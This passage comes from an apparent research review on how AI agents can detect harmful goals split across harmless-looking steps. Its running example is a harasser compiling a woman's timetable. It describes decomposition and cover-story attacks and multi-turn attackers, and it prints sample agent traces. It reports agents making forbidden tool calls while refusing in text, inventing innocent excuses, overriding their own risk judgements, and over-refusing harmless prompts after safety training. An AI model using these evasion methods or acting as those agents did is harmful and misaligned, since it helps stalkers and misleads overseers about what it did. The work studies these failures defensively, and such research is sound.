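But this calculation makes no distinction between a user who looks up a plumber, tabulates some expenses and emails a landlord, and a user who looks up a woman, tabulates her week and emails it to someone else. To see how much evidence it discards, suppose that the three steps occur in 20%, 15% and 15% of benign sessions. By chance, all three would occur together in 0.45% of them. Suppose that all three steps are about the same private person in only one in 30 of those cases. The probability of the full combination under a benign goal is then 0.00015. A harasser aims all the steps at one person on purpose, so let the probability under a harmful goal be 0.3:

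joint likelihood ratio = 0.3 ÷ 0.00015 = 2,000

odds of a harmful goal = 2,000 ÷ 999 ≈ 2

probability of a harmful goal = 2,000 ÷ 2,999 ≈ 67%

In a million sessions, about 300 harassers and 150 people like the son would make this combination of requests. The individual steps raise the odds that the user is a harasser by a factor of 60. The way the steps relate to one another raises those odds by a further factor of about 33, which judging each step separately misses.

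The exact calculation still multiplies ratios, but it considers each step in light of the previous ones:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃ | goal) = P(s₁ | goal) × P(s₂ | s₁, goal) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, goal)

Relations between steps can also weaken the evidence. If almost everyone who makes a timetable of another person's week then emails it to somebody, the email adds very little evidence once the agent has seen the timetable, and multiplying by 5 would exaggerate the danger.

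The 67% figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. The probability would fall to 17% if ten times as many benign users wanted this combination, or if harassment were ten times rarer.

### Where the priors come from

The plan recognition literature has little guidance on choosing priors. Charniak and Goldman wanted to collect statistics for the probabilities in their networks, but admitted that "we have no idea how to go about doing this". Ramírez and Geffner leave the priors to the user of their method, and they made all goals equally likely in their tests. With equal priors for harassment and benign use, the ratio of 60 in the worked example would give a 98% probability of harassment.

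*Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* studies a more realistic situation, in which a few hostile agents hide in a large, mostly harmless simulated population. According to the paper, most previous research had studied agents that act openly.

A provider could estimate a prior from the accounts it has banned, but that would count only the misuse it detected. A provider that often misses decomposed tasks would then conclude that they are rare. The prior should also depend on where the agent works, for instance at a home-care agency. Baker and colleagues' formula allows for this because it uses the probability of a goal given the environment.

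Any prior expectations a language model has come from its training and instructions. It doesn't normally look up a prior or calculate one. If half the examples in an agent's safety training were harmful, the agent might learn to expect harm far more often than real users intend it.

### Users who choose ordinary-looking steps

In a later chapter on plan recognition, Kautz distinguishes "intended" recognition, where people act in ways meant to make their intentions clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer can't assume this. A conversation with an AI agent is usually closer to intended recognition, because people explain what they want in order to get it. A hostile user can exploit this by giving a false explanation.

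Geib and Goldman acknowledge that their program takes its observations to be true and in the right order, an assumption that an observer of hostile agents has to question. A user's statement is certain evidence only that the user made it, and its value depends on how often benign and harmful users would say the same thing. Suppose that 30% of benign users who request the full timetable combination mention that they are arranging care, and that 1.5% of harassers do. The remark then has a likelihood ratio of 1/20 and lowers the probability of harm from 67% to about 9%. If harassers learn that the remark works and start making it as often as benign users, the ratio becomes 1 and the probability should stay at 67%. A ratio that a provider estimated from last year's misuse could therefore be badly wrong this year.

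Hostile users also violate the assumption that people prefer efficient plans. They may add harmless requests, take a roundabout route or wait between steps to avoid notice. An observer who expects efficiency will mistake the extra steps for noise or for signs of a different goal.

This kind of disguise has limits. The harasser still has to find out where the woman will be and get that information to the recipient. He can do some of this outside the session, but any required step he gives to the agent remains visible. Steps taken to hide the goal can also be evidence of it. In Geib and Goldman's plan library, theft and vandalism both end with the intruder hiding the traces. A request to remove the woman's name from the timetable before sending it would make little sense from someone arranging care, since a new carer needs to know whose timetable it is.

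### Several goals at once

A session often serves more than one goal. Someone organising a school reunion might look up forty former classmates, draft invitations and book a hall, but also gather information about one ex-girlfriend's weekly routine. If the agent looks for the single goal that best explains the session, it will choose the reunion. It needs to consider whether some steps serve a second goal, and the steps that serve only the reunion are weak evidence that there isn't one.

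Plan recognition systems can infer more than one goal from a sequence of actions. If an intruder takes full control of a system and also changes a web page, Geib and Goldman's program infers both theft and vandalism, because neither goal explains both actions. Ramírez and Geffner include combinations of goals in the list of possible goals and use a planning program to find one plan that achieves every goal in a combination.

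However, an agent that searches a long session for harmful subsets of steps will probably find some group that looks harmful by coincidence. A session with 10 steps contains 120 possible groups of three, and a session with 20 steps contains 1,140. The agent should compare how often such a group appears anywhere in a harmful session with how often one appears anywhere in a benign session of the same length. Similarly, Baker and colleagues warn that an observer who can add any number of intermediate goals can explain any path. Their model counters this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability.

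People can also switch goals. When Baker and colleagues asked participants what the dot had been aiming for earlier in its path, a model that assumed a single fixed goal correlated with their answers at only 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the model that allowed changes. But the more readily a model infers a change, the less weight it gives to earlier actions. At the extreme, it becomes the crude rule that considers only the latest movement. Similarly, an agent that treats every request as a new project will no longer consider the search when it sends the email.

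Their third experiment suggests that repetition is a better clue. Participants were more likely to infer that the dot had an intermediate destination if it detoured through the same spot from several starting points. Similarly, if a user's apparently unrelated projects keep involving the same woman, that is evidence that she is the purpose of at least some of them.

### Harmful intentions and harmful outcomes

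Plan recognition produces probabilities for goals. An agent that wants to prevent harm also needs to know how likely each goal is to cause it:

P(harm | steps) = the sum over all goals of P(harm | goal, steps) × P(goal | steps)

In the timetable example, suppose the timetable leads to harm half the time if the goal is harassment and 1% of the time if the goal is benign. If the probability of a harmful goal is 67%, the probability of harm is about 34%.

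The charity coordinator's public rota presents the opposite problem. The chance that she means harm might be 0.1%, but if there is a 5% chance that a burglar will use the rota, the chance of harm is about 5%. The agent can predict this without knowing her motives. This doesn't settle how likely harm must be before an agent should stop.

Someone other than the user may intend the harm. A friend of the harasser might request the timetable, believing it is for a surprise party. The friend's goal is benign, so the agent would have to infer the recipient's goal from an email address and whatever the friend has been told.

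A harmful intention can also fail to produce harm, for instance if the woman moved away a year ago and the whole timetable is out of date. The agent should still take the intention into account, because a harasser who receives a useless timetable will probably ask for another.

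## What reasoning before each action adds, and how it misses

A reasoning model can work out a user's goal in writing before each tool call. Whatever it writes joins its context, so it can build on a conclusion in the next sentence, or at a later step if the software keeps the trace. To detect a decomposed task, a trace would need to do five things, in roughly this order:

1. Recall the earlier steps.
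2. Link them to the same person or object.
3. Propose goals that would explain them.
4. Predict the result of the next tool call.
5. Compare that result with a safety rule.

### Two traces for the timetable

Suppose the agent in the timetable example has searched for the woman's habits and made the table. One search result was a news report about her restraining order against a man called Dale. The user now asks the agent to email the file. A trace that detects the harm might read:

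> The user wants this file sent to an address I haven't seen before. It's the timetable I made from my first search, so all three requests are about the same woman. Someone arranging her care might want this, or someone hoping to find her alone. The news report says she has a restraining order against a man called Dale, and the address is in the name Dale. If I send the file, he'll know where she is every Thursday at six, and I can't take it back. I'm not allowed to help track a person who hasn't agreed to it, so I won't send it.

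If the agent had not linked the requests, it would have seen only an email with an attachment. If it had considered only the care explanation, it might have overlooked the name. Because it predicted what Dale could do with the file, it stopped before sending it.

With exactly the same context, an agent might instead write:

> The user wants the timetable emailed. It's saved as a spreadsheet and the address is valid. They're probably planning a surprise visit, so a short, friendly covering note would suit. I'll attach the file and send it.

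In this trace, the agent recalls only the latest step. It proposes a single goal, which nothing in the session supports, and predicts only whether the email will arrive. It never mentions a rule. The trace is a competent plan for sending an email, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would see no problem with it.

If the user were the son arranging his father's care, the same five operations should lead the agent to send the file, because the address would belong to the carer and every step would make sense as part of arranging that care.

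### Recalling and linking the steps

To link two steps, a model has to combine facts it holds separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can do this without writing out their reasoning. They invented 693 sets of facts, each about a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, and trained four models on the individual facts. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, so that the models could learn the skill. They then tested the models on the combined question for the other 243.

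All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts. They usually answered correctly when they could reason step by step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Part of the reason may be that information passes through a model's layers in a fixed order. If the model finds the spouse's name in a late layer, it can't go back to an earlier layer to look up the birthplace. Writing the name down sends it through all the layers again. Layer order isn't the whole explanation, though, because Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to learn the facts in the right order of layers and it still failed.

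Other findings in the same paper weaken the strong case that this result seems to make for written reasoning. Models could combine two invented facts without writing when both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. In the timetable example, the search, the table and the email are all in one prompt, so an agent might connect them to the same woman without written reasoning. Models could also combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training, which is roughly what an agent does when it connects a detail of the session with its general knowledge.

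A model can have every fact in its prompt and still not use them all. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. On average, 15 models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. When they received all the pieces together in a list, they scored only about 5% lower, so most of the drop came from spreading the instruction over several turns rather than from rewording it.

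The two reasoning models among the 15, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, about as much as the others. Laban and colleagues suggest that length is part of the problem. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with what the user had said.

For detection, the models' inconsistency may matter more than their average performance. Their best runs were only 16% worse when the instruction arrived in pieces, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. If detection is equally erratic, an agent may connect the steps in one session and fail to in the next, so a harasser who meets a refusal can start again. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. That would matter little in a session of three steps, but in a session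 of twenty, the step that reveals the harmful goal is likely to be in the middle.

An agent could compensate by restating the earlier steps in its reasoning. Laban and colleagues tried something similar by having the simulated user repeat all the earlier pieces of the instruction at every turn. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, while a single recap at the end raised it to 77. The model scored 93 when it received the whole instruction at once. Recall was therefore part of the difficulty, but the models had also committed to early answers and built on them.

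Later tests have had mixed results on how much reasoning helps. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, switching on reasoning raised the scores of all five model families that allowed it by 7 to 14 percentage points. The gains were smallest on tests of whether the model could hold back from an action. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning on maths and database questions where the user's intent changed along the way, and found no meaningful improvement. The paper tentatively suggests that models learn to use whatever is in their context, but when a user changes their mind, models need to discard some of it.

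Detecting a decomposed task depends more on keeping old information than on discarding it, so the *Hy-MultiTurn* gains are probably the better guide to recall. But an agent that has detected harm must then hold back an action, and reasoning helped least with that. In Laban and colleagues' test, the user's first message always gave the overall aim, which the user in the timetable example leaves out.

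### Proposing a goal that nobody has stated

Models sometimes misunderstand intent even when users aren't hiding it. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models were generally better at understanding intent, but size didn't guarantee success. It left the effect of explicit reasoning to future research. According to *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025), models given an ambiguous request usually supply a default interpretation and seldom ask for more context. The surprise visit in the failed trace is one such default interpretation.

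In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on unstated harmful goals. They split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four incomplete fragments, scattered these through unrelated text and asked the model, in neutral words, to put the information together. They also did the same with benign goals, which shows whether a model can find and combine the fragments at all.

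OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed between 95% and 100% of the benign goals, even when the fragments were scattered through 64,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Yet it was far more likely to fulfil harmful goals that it had to reconstruct than ones it could read outright. It may not have reconstructed every harmful goal, but difficulty in combining the fragments can't explain most of the failures, so the model seems to have assembled the goals without judging whether they were harmful.

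Two features of the test limit what it can show about agents. In about 54% of the divided requests, at least one fragment contained some hint of harm, so the model had more evidence than the steps in the timetable example would provide. The fragments also described a procedure. The model had to infer what to write, whereas the agent in the timetable example has to infer why someone wants something, which is probably harder.

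### Predicting what a tool call will do

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models control of a desktop computer and 90 tasks that a careful agent would question or refuse. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name and ran it without opening it, which deleted all the files. In another, the user asks the agent to share some agenda notes with colleagues, and the agent also shares the user's private notes.

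On average, the models intended to press on regardless of safety, feasibility or context in 81% of the tasks, and they fully carried out the undesirable action in 41%. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the rates don't describe everyday use. A model can apparently reason at length without considering consequences, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the worst rate, at 96%, and o4-mini did slightly worse than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

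Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context and their past actions. This lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 63% to 21% and GPT-4.1's from 84% to 44%, so those two models must already have been able to foresee many of the problems. Most of the others improved less, and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got slightly worse.

### Comparing the result with a rule

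Developers have put most effort into the last of the five operations. Earlier safety training used written rules only to label examples of good and bad answers, and the model had to work out the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a model the text of the rules and how to reason about them.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model prompts with the relevant rules in the system prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answers. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the resulting examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being given them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model that is given the rules helps score the answers.

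In OpenAI's example, a user wants an untraceable way to take payments so that the police can't find him. He writes the request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning trace, OpenAI's o1 model decodes the request, identifies the aim of avoiding the police, cites the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. According to OpenAI, o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules) and at answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

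This does involve uncovering a hidden purpose, but the purpose is in plain words once o1 has decoded the message. An agent with the timetable could recite the rule against profiling people without their consent and still fail to recognize that it applies. Training a model to reason about rules will help with decomposed tasks only to the extent that the model can do the four earlier operations.

Other researchers have since developed safety training for open reasoning models, and Fu and colleagues tested two kinds, SafePath and STAR-1, on a small model. Both raised the share of openly harmful requests that the model did not fulfil from 72% to 100%. When the goal was scattered among fragments, SafePath raised the share from 34% to 82%, and STAR-1 raised it to 55%. But the training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Its refusal rate on a set of them rose from 1.6% to 41% with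 SafePath and to 36% with STAR-1. Much of the apparent gain in detection could therefore be a general reluctance to answer.

### Four kinds of miss

An agent that carries out a decomposed task despite having enough evidence to detect it has missed in one of four ways:

- It never asks what the steps are for.
- It asks, and answers with an innocent explanation that it has made up.
- It works out the purpose only after the damaging step.
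- It works out the purpose in time and proceeds anyway.

Researchers distinguish these misses by reading traces, but a trace may not show what drove the action. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) gives an example in which a model plans in its trace to avoid harmful content, then includes it in the answer. In *TrustMI* (2026), researchers altered Qwen3.5-9B's internal representation of how far to trust the user. This changed how often the model refused harmful agent tasks, even though they left it to write its own reasoning. One trace can also contain several misses. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels 1,018 harmful traces sentence by sentence, and they average 56 sentences each.

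### The agent never asks

Fu and colleagues counted failures in GPT-oss-20b's traces at three levels of reasoning effort, using 900 prompts in which the harmful goal was scattered through 16,000 tokens of text. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Reasoning effort | Average trace length | Harm not recognised | Warned but complied | Share of failures in which the model didn't recognise the harm |
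|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 72.7% | 20.3% | 78% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 21.7% | 17.7% | 55% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 13.0% | 10.0% | 57% |

When reasoning effort rose from low to high, cases in which the model failed to recognise the harm fell by more than four fifths, while cases in which it gave a warning but complied fell by about half. This is good evidence that reasoning can improve detection itself. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort. Even at high effort, the model failed to recognise the harm more often than it gave a warning and complied.

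Fu and colleagues caution that better recognition may not be the only reason for the improvement. The counts cover one model that was not using tools. The category "Harm not recognised" covers both a model that never considered the purpose and one that considered it and found nothing wrong.

Shayegani and colleagues report clearer examples of agents never considering whether they should act. In one task, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment on someone's social media post. The file contains a death threat. GPT-4.1 opened it, quoted the threat in its reasoning, then worked out where to click and which keyboard shortcuts would copy the text. The researchers call this execution-first bias, in which the agent thinks about how to act and overlooks whether it should.

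An agent can also stick to an early judgement after the conversation has changed. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests models that read both images and text on conversations where unsafe intent may emerge late. In one case, GPT-4.1 kept giving details about a site's perimeter after the user's request had become clearly suspicious. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in the paper's examples that consistently refused, with a clear reason, once the intent was explicit. The paper recommends that models keep an estimate of risk throughout a conversation and update it as the intent changes, which is much like carrying forward the odds of a harmful goal from one step to the next.

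### The agent invents an innocent explanation

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that some models' reasoning leads them to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests, with no attempt at deception, to open models trained to reason about subjects such as maths and code. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but the reasoning versions did so between 60% and 95% of the time.

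In 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, depending on the model, the trace contained at least one sentence that excused the request. For example, when asked for a strategy to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user hadn't said so. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical or that the user was just curious. Such phrases didn't appear in the training data of one of the models, s1.1, so it hadn't copied them.

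In more than 85% of the traces that contained an excuse, the model also identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

Reasoning traces can mislead, but the excuses probably did influence what the models did. In one example from s1.1, the model's internal signal of the request's harmfulness weakened as the excuses accumulated. When the researchers strengthened that signal right after an excuse, the model's answers became less harmful and it began to refuse again.

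The problem appears to come from reasoning training that leaves out safety. After just 50 examples of safety reasoning were added to its training, s1.1 refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept about the same reasoning ability. Developers such as OpenAI already include safety reasoning in their training, so the 60% to 95% rates are weak evidence about leading models.

In Yong and Bach's tests, the innocent explanation was nearly always wrong because they chose unambiguously harmful requests. When each step looks harmless, an innocent explanation will be true for most users, including the son. The agent's mistake is accepting it without checking it against the rest of the session.

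This makes the failure hard to fix through training. If a developer penalised every reasoning trace that guesses at a benign purpose, the agent would explain away fewer harmful goals, but it would also get worse at recognising harmless tasks that resemble harmful ones. Training it to compare explanations, as abduction requires, would avoid this problem, but would need examples in which the innocent explanation is sometimes correct.

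### The agent realises too late

Single-answer tests can't show that an agent noticed a problem too late, because the agent takes no steps before answering. Shayegani and colleagues describe a harmless example. An agent asked to crop an image to negative dimensions opened the image editor, loaded the picture and selected the crop tool before it noted that the dimensions were invalid, although this was clear from the request.

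Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, studied a case with more at stake. They placed six models in simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, gave them tools with access to sensitive records, and tried to get them to misuse those tools. They then counted the runs in which the agent's final message refused the request even though the agent had already attempted a forbidden tool call.

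Some system prompts told the agent to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool. Even with those prompts, there were 219 such runs, and in 167 of them the agent had made exactly one forbidden call. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged it to use tools. It refused in 266 runs, all of which would count as successes if judged only by the final message, but in 211 of them it had already attempted what it was refusing to do.

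Some of these runs may not be cases of late recognition, since the agent could have seen the problem before making the call and gone ahead anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira say that the order of events doesn't always show what the model intended.

An agent may also recognize a harmful goal late because the evidence arrived late. In the log that Cisco Talos described, the user mentioned the Android televisions only after the model had built the basic tool, so reasoning at the start could not have taken them into account. The delay is avoidable when the agent already has the evidence but has not yet reasoned about it. In the timetable example, the news report about the restraining order arrives with the first search, two steps before the email, so an agent that makes the connection only after sending the file had two opportunities to make it sooner. Predicting the result of each tool call is a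 direct safeguard, because it prompts the agent to consider who will receive the file while it can still decide not to send it.

### The agent recognises the harm and proceeds

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how several open reasoning models responded to 2,000 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. In nearly 80% of the unsafe responses analysed, the model first identified the risk and then overrode its own judgement. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 94%.

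Mao and colleagues then sorted the overrides. In 37% to 41% of them, depending on the model, the trace reinterpreted the request as innocent, which is the miss that Yong and Bach describe. In 57% to 59%, the model still classed the request as harmful but treated a warning or disclaimer as enough and answered anyway. The remaining few involved muddled logic.

Overriding is therefore the main failure when a prompt is harmful as a whole, whereas most failures in Fu and colleagues' traces, where the harmful goal was scattered, came from not recognising the goal. We would expect this difference if scattering a goal mainly makes it harder to notice, but the models and methods also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

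When an agent recognises an attack but proceeds anyway, the warning may appear only in its reasoning trace. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted 4,972 unsafe runs with an automated keyword search, so their proportions are approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the attack and proceeded in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs. In one, it recognised a jailbreak, resolved not to help anyone bypass security, and then tried to read four sets of live passwords and keys. It reasoned that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. They did stop it in that run, but other runs had no such controls.

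Claude also had by far the fewest unsafe runs, largely because it often declined to use the tools at all. In nearly half of its unsafe runs, GPT-5.2 hedged or refused in its text while carrying out the forbidden action. DeepSeek V3.2 complied without any sign of resistance in 39% of its unsafe runs.

Models sometimes give very weak reasons for proceeding. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, o4-mini wrote that a file permission was insecure and recommended a safer one, but then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

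*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), whose updated results include models from 2026, has each model judge its own actions in a separate session. GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 misaligned runs as unethical, and Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 as unethical. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs. The models could recognise the problem when asked, but these figures don't show that they recognised it while working, because a model that reasons about purpose only when prompted would produce the same result.

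More reasoning is unlikely to help an agent that has already reached the right conclusion. Mao and colleagues instead took traces in which a model recognised the harm but went on to override that judgement. They kept the recognition, rewrote the rest so that it led to a safe response, and trained the model on the result. On five safety tests, Qwen3-32B's average score for unsafe behaviour fell from 39.8 to 6.1, while its average on maths, science and coding tests fell only from 85.8 to 84.9. This training could help only if the agent first worked out what the timetable was for.

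## Reasoning and non-reasoning models compared on decomposed tasks

The most direct test of whether reasoning helps is to run the same agent on the same decomposed tasks with reasoning on and with it off. Many current models allow this, but few researchers have done it. Most benchmarks of multi-step misuse run each model only in its default settings, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models.

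### What a fair comparison needs

A test of whether reasoning helps should run the same model with reasoning on and off. If a reasoning model from one company refuses more often than a non-reasoning model from another, the cause could be a difference in size, general ability or safety training rather than reasoning. Turning reasoning off can also affect more than reasoning, since the developer may have done most of the model's safety training with reasoning on, but it changes far less than switching models does.

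The tools, requests and history should also match. This takes care, because an agent's early choices affect what it sees later. In the timetable example, a reasoning agent might open one more search result, find the news report about the restraining order, and reach the email with more evidence than the non-reasoning agent. Finding more evidence would be a real benefit of reasoning, but it is different from making better use of the same evidence. Researchers can separate the two by giving both versions the same recorded history and testing only the next step, or by logging which pages each version opened.

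Pairing each harmful task with a benign twin shows whether reasoning has improved detection or only made the agent more cautious. The scoring also has to separate refusing from failing. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails partway does less harm than one that finishes, but it hasn't detected the harmful goal.

### How the scores can disagree

Researchers mostly report the attack success rate, the refusal rate (the share of tasks that the agent explicitly declines) or a harm score, which measures how much of each harmful task the agent completes.

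Suppose agent A refuses 30 of 100 harmful tasks and completes the other 70, while agent B refuses none, completes 40 and bungles 60. B looks safer by attack success rate and A looks safer by refusal rate. Now suppose A completes 95 of the 100 benign twins and B completes 45. A simple correction is:

adjusted rate = harmful tasks completed ÷ benign twins completed

This gives 74% for A and 89% for B, so B carries out nearly every harmful task that it is able to. (The correction assumes that each harmful task is about as hard as its twin.)

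Real results also show that a low refusal rate does not always mean a high rate of harmful task completion. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave their undivided tasks to a small Llama model with its refusal training removed, and it neither refused nor completed any of them. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o never refused a harmful task, yet its harm score was only 0.31.

Studies can define a successful attack differently even when they use the same tasks. On one set of multi-turn tasks, the benchmark's creators count an attack as successful only if the agent completes it, whereas *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) counts every harmful run whose final response is not a refusal. An attack that the agent attempts but fails to complete, without refusing, is therefore successful only under the second definition. That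 definition would also count an agent as safe if it carried out the forbidden action and then refused in its closing message, as some agents did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harm that builds up over individually legitimate steps, avoids this problem by evaluating what the agent executes.

### STAC

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls. Every call except the last is harmless on its own. In one example, a series of ordinary file-housekeeping requests destroys the only copy of an important document. An automated pipeline writes each chain and runs it in a simulated environment to confirm that it works. The environments cover banking, travel, office work and web browsing.

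The researchers write the early steps into the tested agent's history as though it had already carried them out. An attacking model then has up to three turns to get the agent to take the last step. GPT-4.1 judges whether the attack reached its goal and whether the agent recognised malicious intent and refused.

Across eight models, the average attack success rate rose from 80.0% after the first of these turns to 91.2% after the third. The average refusal rate was below 2% at every turn.

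The closest these results come to a test of reasoning is a comparison of two Mistral models. Attacks succeeded 91.3% of the time against Mistral-Small, a non-reasoning model, and 77.8% of the time against Magistral-Small, a reasoning model. But Magistral-Small refused slightly less often (2.3% against 2.9%), and Li, He and colleagues attribute its lower attack success rate to its inability to finish some of the tasks. The lower rate therefore probably reflects weaker ability rather than a safety gain from reasoning, which attack success rates alone would not show.

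The benchmark also tests trajectory-level judgement less cleanly than its design suggests. On 390 of the cases, the researchers compared the full attack with a single prompt that asked for the final step without the earlier ones. The single prompt succeeded 72.8% of the time and the full attack 95.1%. They read the gap as evidence that spreading out the steps gets past safety mechanisms. However, the refusal rate was only 0.5% in both conditions, so a drop in refusals does not explain the gap. The earlier steps may have set up what the last one needed, and the full attack also allowed more than one attempt. Since the final step usually succeeded on its own, the agents were often failing to recognise a harmful step even when they saw no others.

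In the tests that produced these success rates, the attacker could see the tools and data in advance. The full attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded 35.5% of the time on a small set of tasks with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover what the environment contained.

### The reasoning prompt in STAC

Li, He and colleagues also wrote a system prompt that makes an agent reason before it acts. Before any tool call, the agent must review the whole conversation, identify everyone the call could affect, list the possible harms and benefits to each, and weigh them by severity and likelihood. If the harms outweigh the benefits, it must refuse. In the prompt, they also warn the agent that an action may look harmless on its own but become harmful in combination with earlier requests.

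With this prompt, first-turn attack success against GPT-4.1 fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, and refusals rose from 1.9% to 29.8%. Listing common agent failures and marking the user's text with a special character, two defences that don't ask for reasoning, each left attack success at about 85%. A prompt to summarise the user's cumulative intent lowered it to 79.3%. Weighing harms therefore helped more than restating the goal, perhaps because the harm in these chains appears only at the last call, so a summary of the earlier calls contains little to object to.

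The gain did not last, because the attacker could read the agent's reply and try again. By the third turn, attack success was back up to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without any defence. Refusals had dropped to 5.8%, so the attacker had overcome most of the agent's initial refusals in two more attempts. Telling the attacker the exact wording of the prompt lowered attack success to 79.5%. The attacker stopped relying on the innocent-looking history and started arguing for exceptions, which gave the agent something to refuse.

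The advantage of reasoning was also much smaller on other models. On Qwen3-32B, first-turn attack success was 71.0% with the reasoning prompt, 70.4% with the list of failures and 72.9% with the special character. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers suggest that the reasoning prompt works better on models that reason better, but they present this as a pattern, not a controlled result.

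These tests don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the prompt tells the agent both to reason and to look for harm. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. Since all 483 cases are attacks, the tests don't measure how often the prompt would stop an honest user.

### Unsafer in Many Turns

In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 365 harmful tasks as conversations averaging 3.2 turns. The agents had real tools, including a file system, a terminal, a web browser and a database. A judge model labeled each run as completed, refused or failed.

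Only 30% of the rewritten tasks are decomposed, meaning that the harmful operation is split across steps. In the other 70%, the operation stays in one piece and the conversation disguises it, for instance with an innocent name. An agent can catch those by working out what the name refers to, without inferring a wider goal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did about equally badly on both kinds, completing 69.4% of the decomposed tasks and 73.2% of the disguised ones, a difference within the margin of error.

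Moving from one turn to several raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2, which was already the easiest to attack, to 27.1 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a smaller test on Claude, lengthening the conversation to 5–10 turns raised the rate further, even when the added turns were unrelated to the attack.

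GPT-5.2 was the only model that used extended reasoning. Its attack success rate still rose by 14.2 points, and Li, Yu and colleagues rightly conclude that reasoning does not resolve the problem. But the rise is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because nobody ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning off. Its final rate of 51% was well below the 79% of Gemini 3 Flash, a model of similar general ability. The researchers attribute this difference to OpenAI's investment in safety training, which is plausible, but reasoning could just as plausibly have contributed.

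The same paper has indirect evidence that extended reasoning isn't always necessary. The researchers let each agent explore its tools in a sandbox beforehand and write itself a list of safety lessons. With that list in context, the attack success rate against Claude fell from 72% to 22%. Claude refused none of 170 harmless tasks, which were general tasks and not benign twins, and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% before. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained an add-on for three small open models that compresses the trajectory into an internal signal before each action. It brought attack success below 8% without any additional written reasoning. Models can evidently combine evidence from several turns without spelling it out, if training or prior experience has taught them what to look for.

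Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether reasoning improves detection either, because all seven of its agents ran with default reasoning settings. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the divided attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the trajectories, the researchers attributed the larger models' failures to overthinking. Here too, reasoning may have lowered attack success without improving detection.

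### Tests that state the harmful goal

*AgentHarm* (2024) is an older benchmark in which the user asks for something harmful in a single message and the agent needs several tool calls to do it. The agent has no hidden goal to infer, so a good score shows only that it refuses openly harmful requests. The harm score includes ability, so an incoherent agent doesn't count as dangerous. *Helpful to a Fault* later ran AgentHarm scenarios over several turns, with an attacker who adapts to the agent's replies, and found that agents completed substantially more of the harmful work than after a single prompt.

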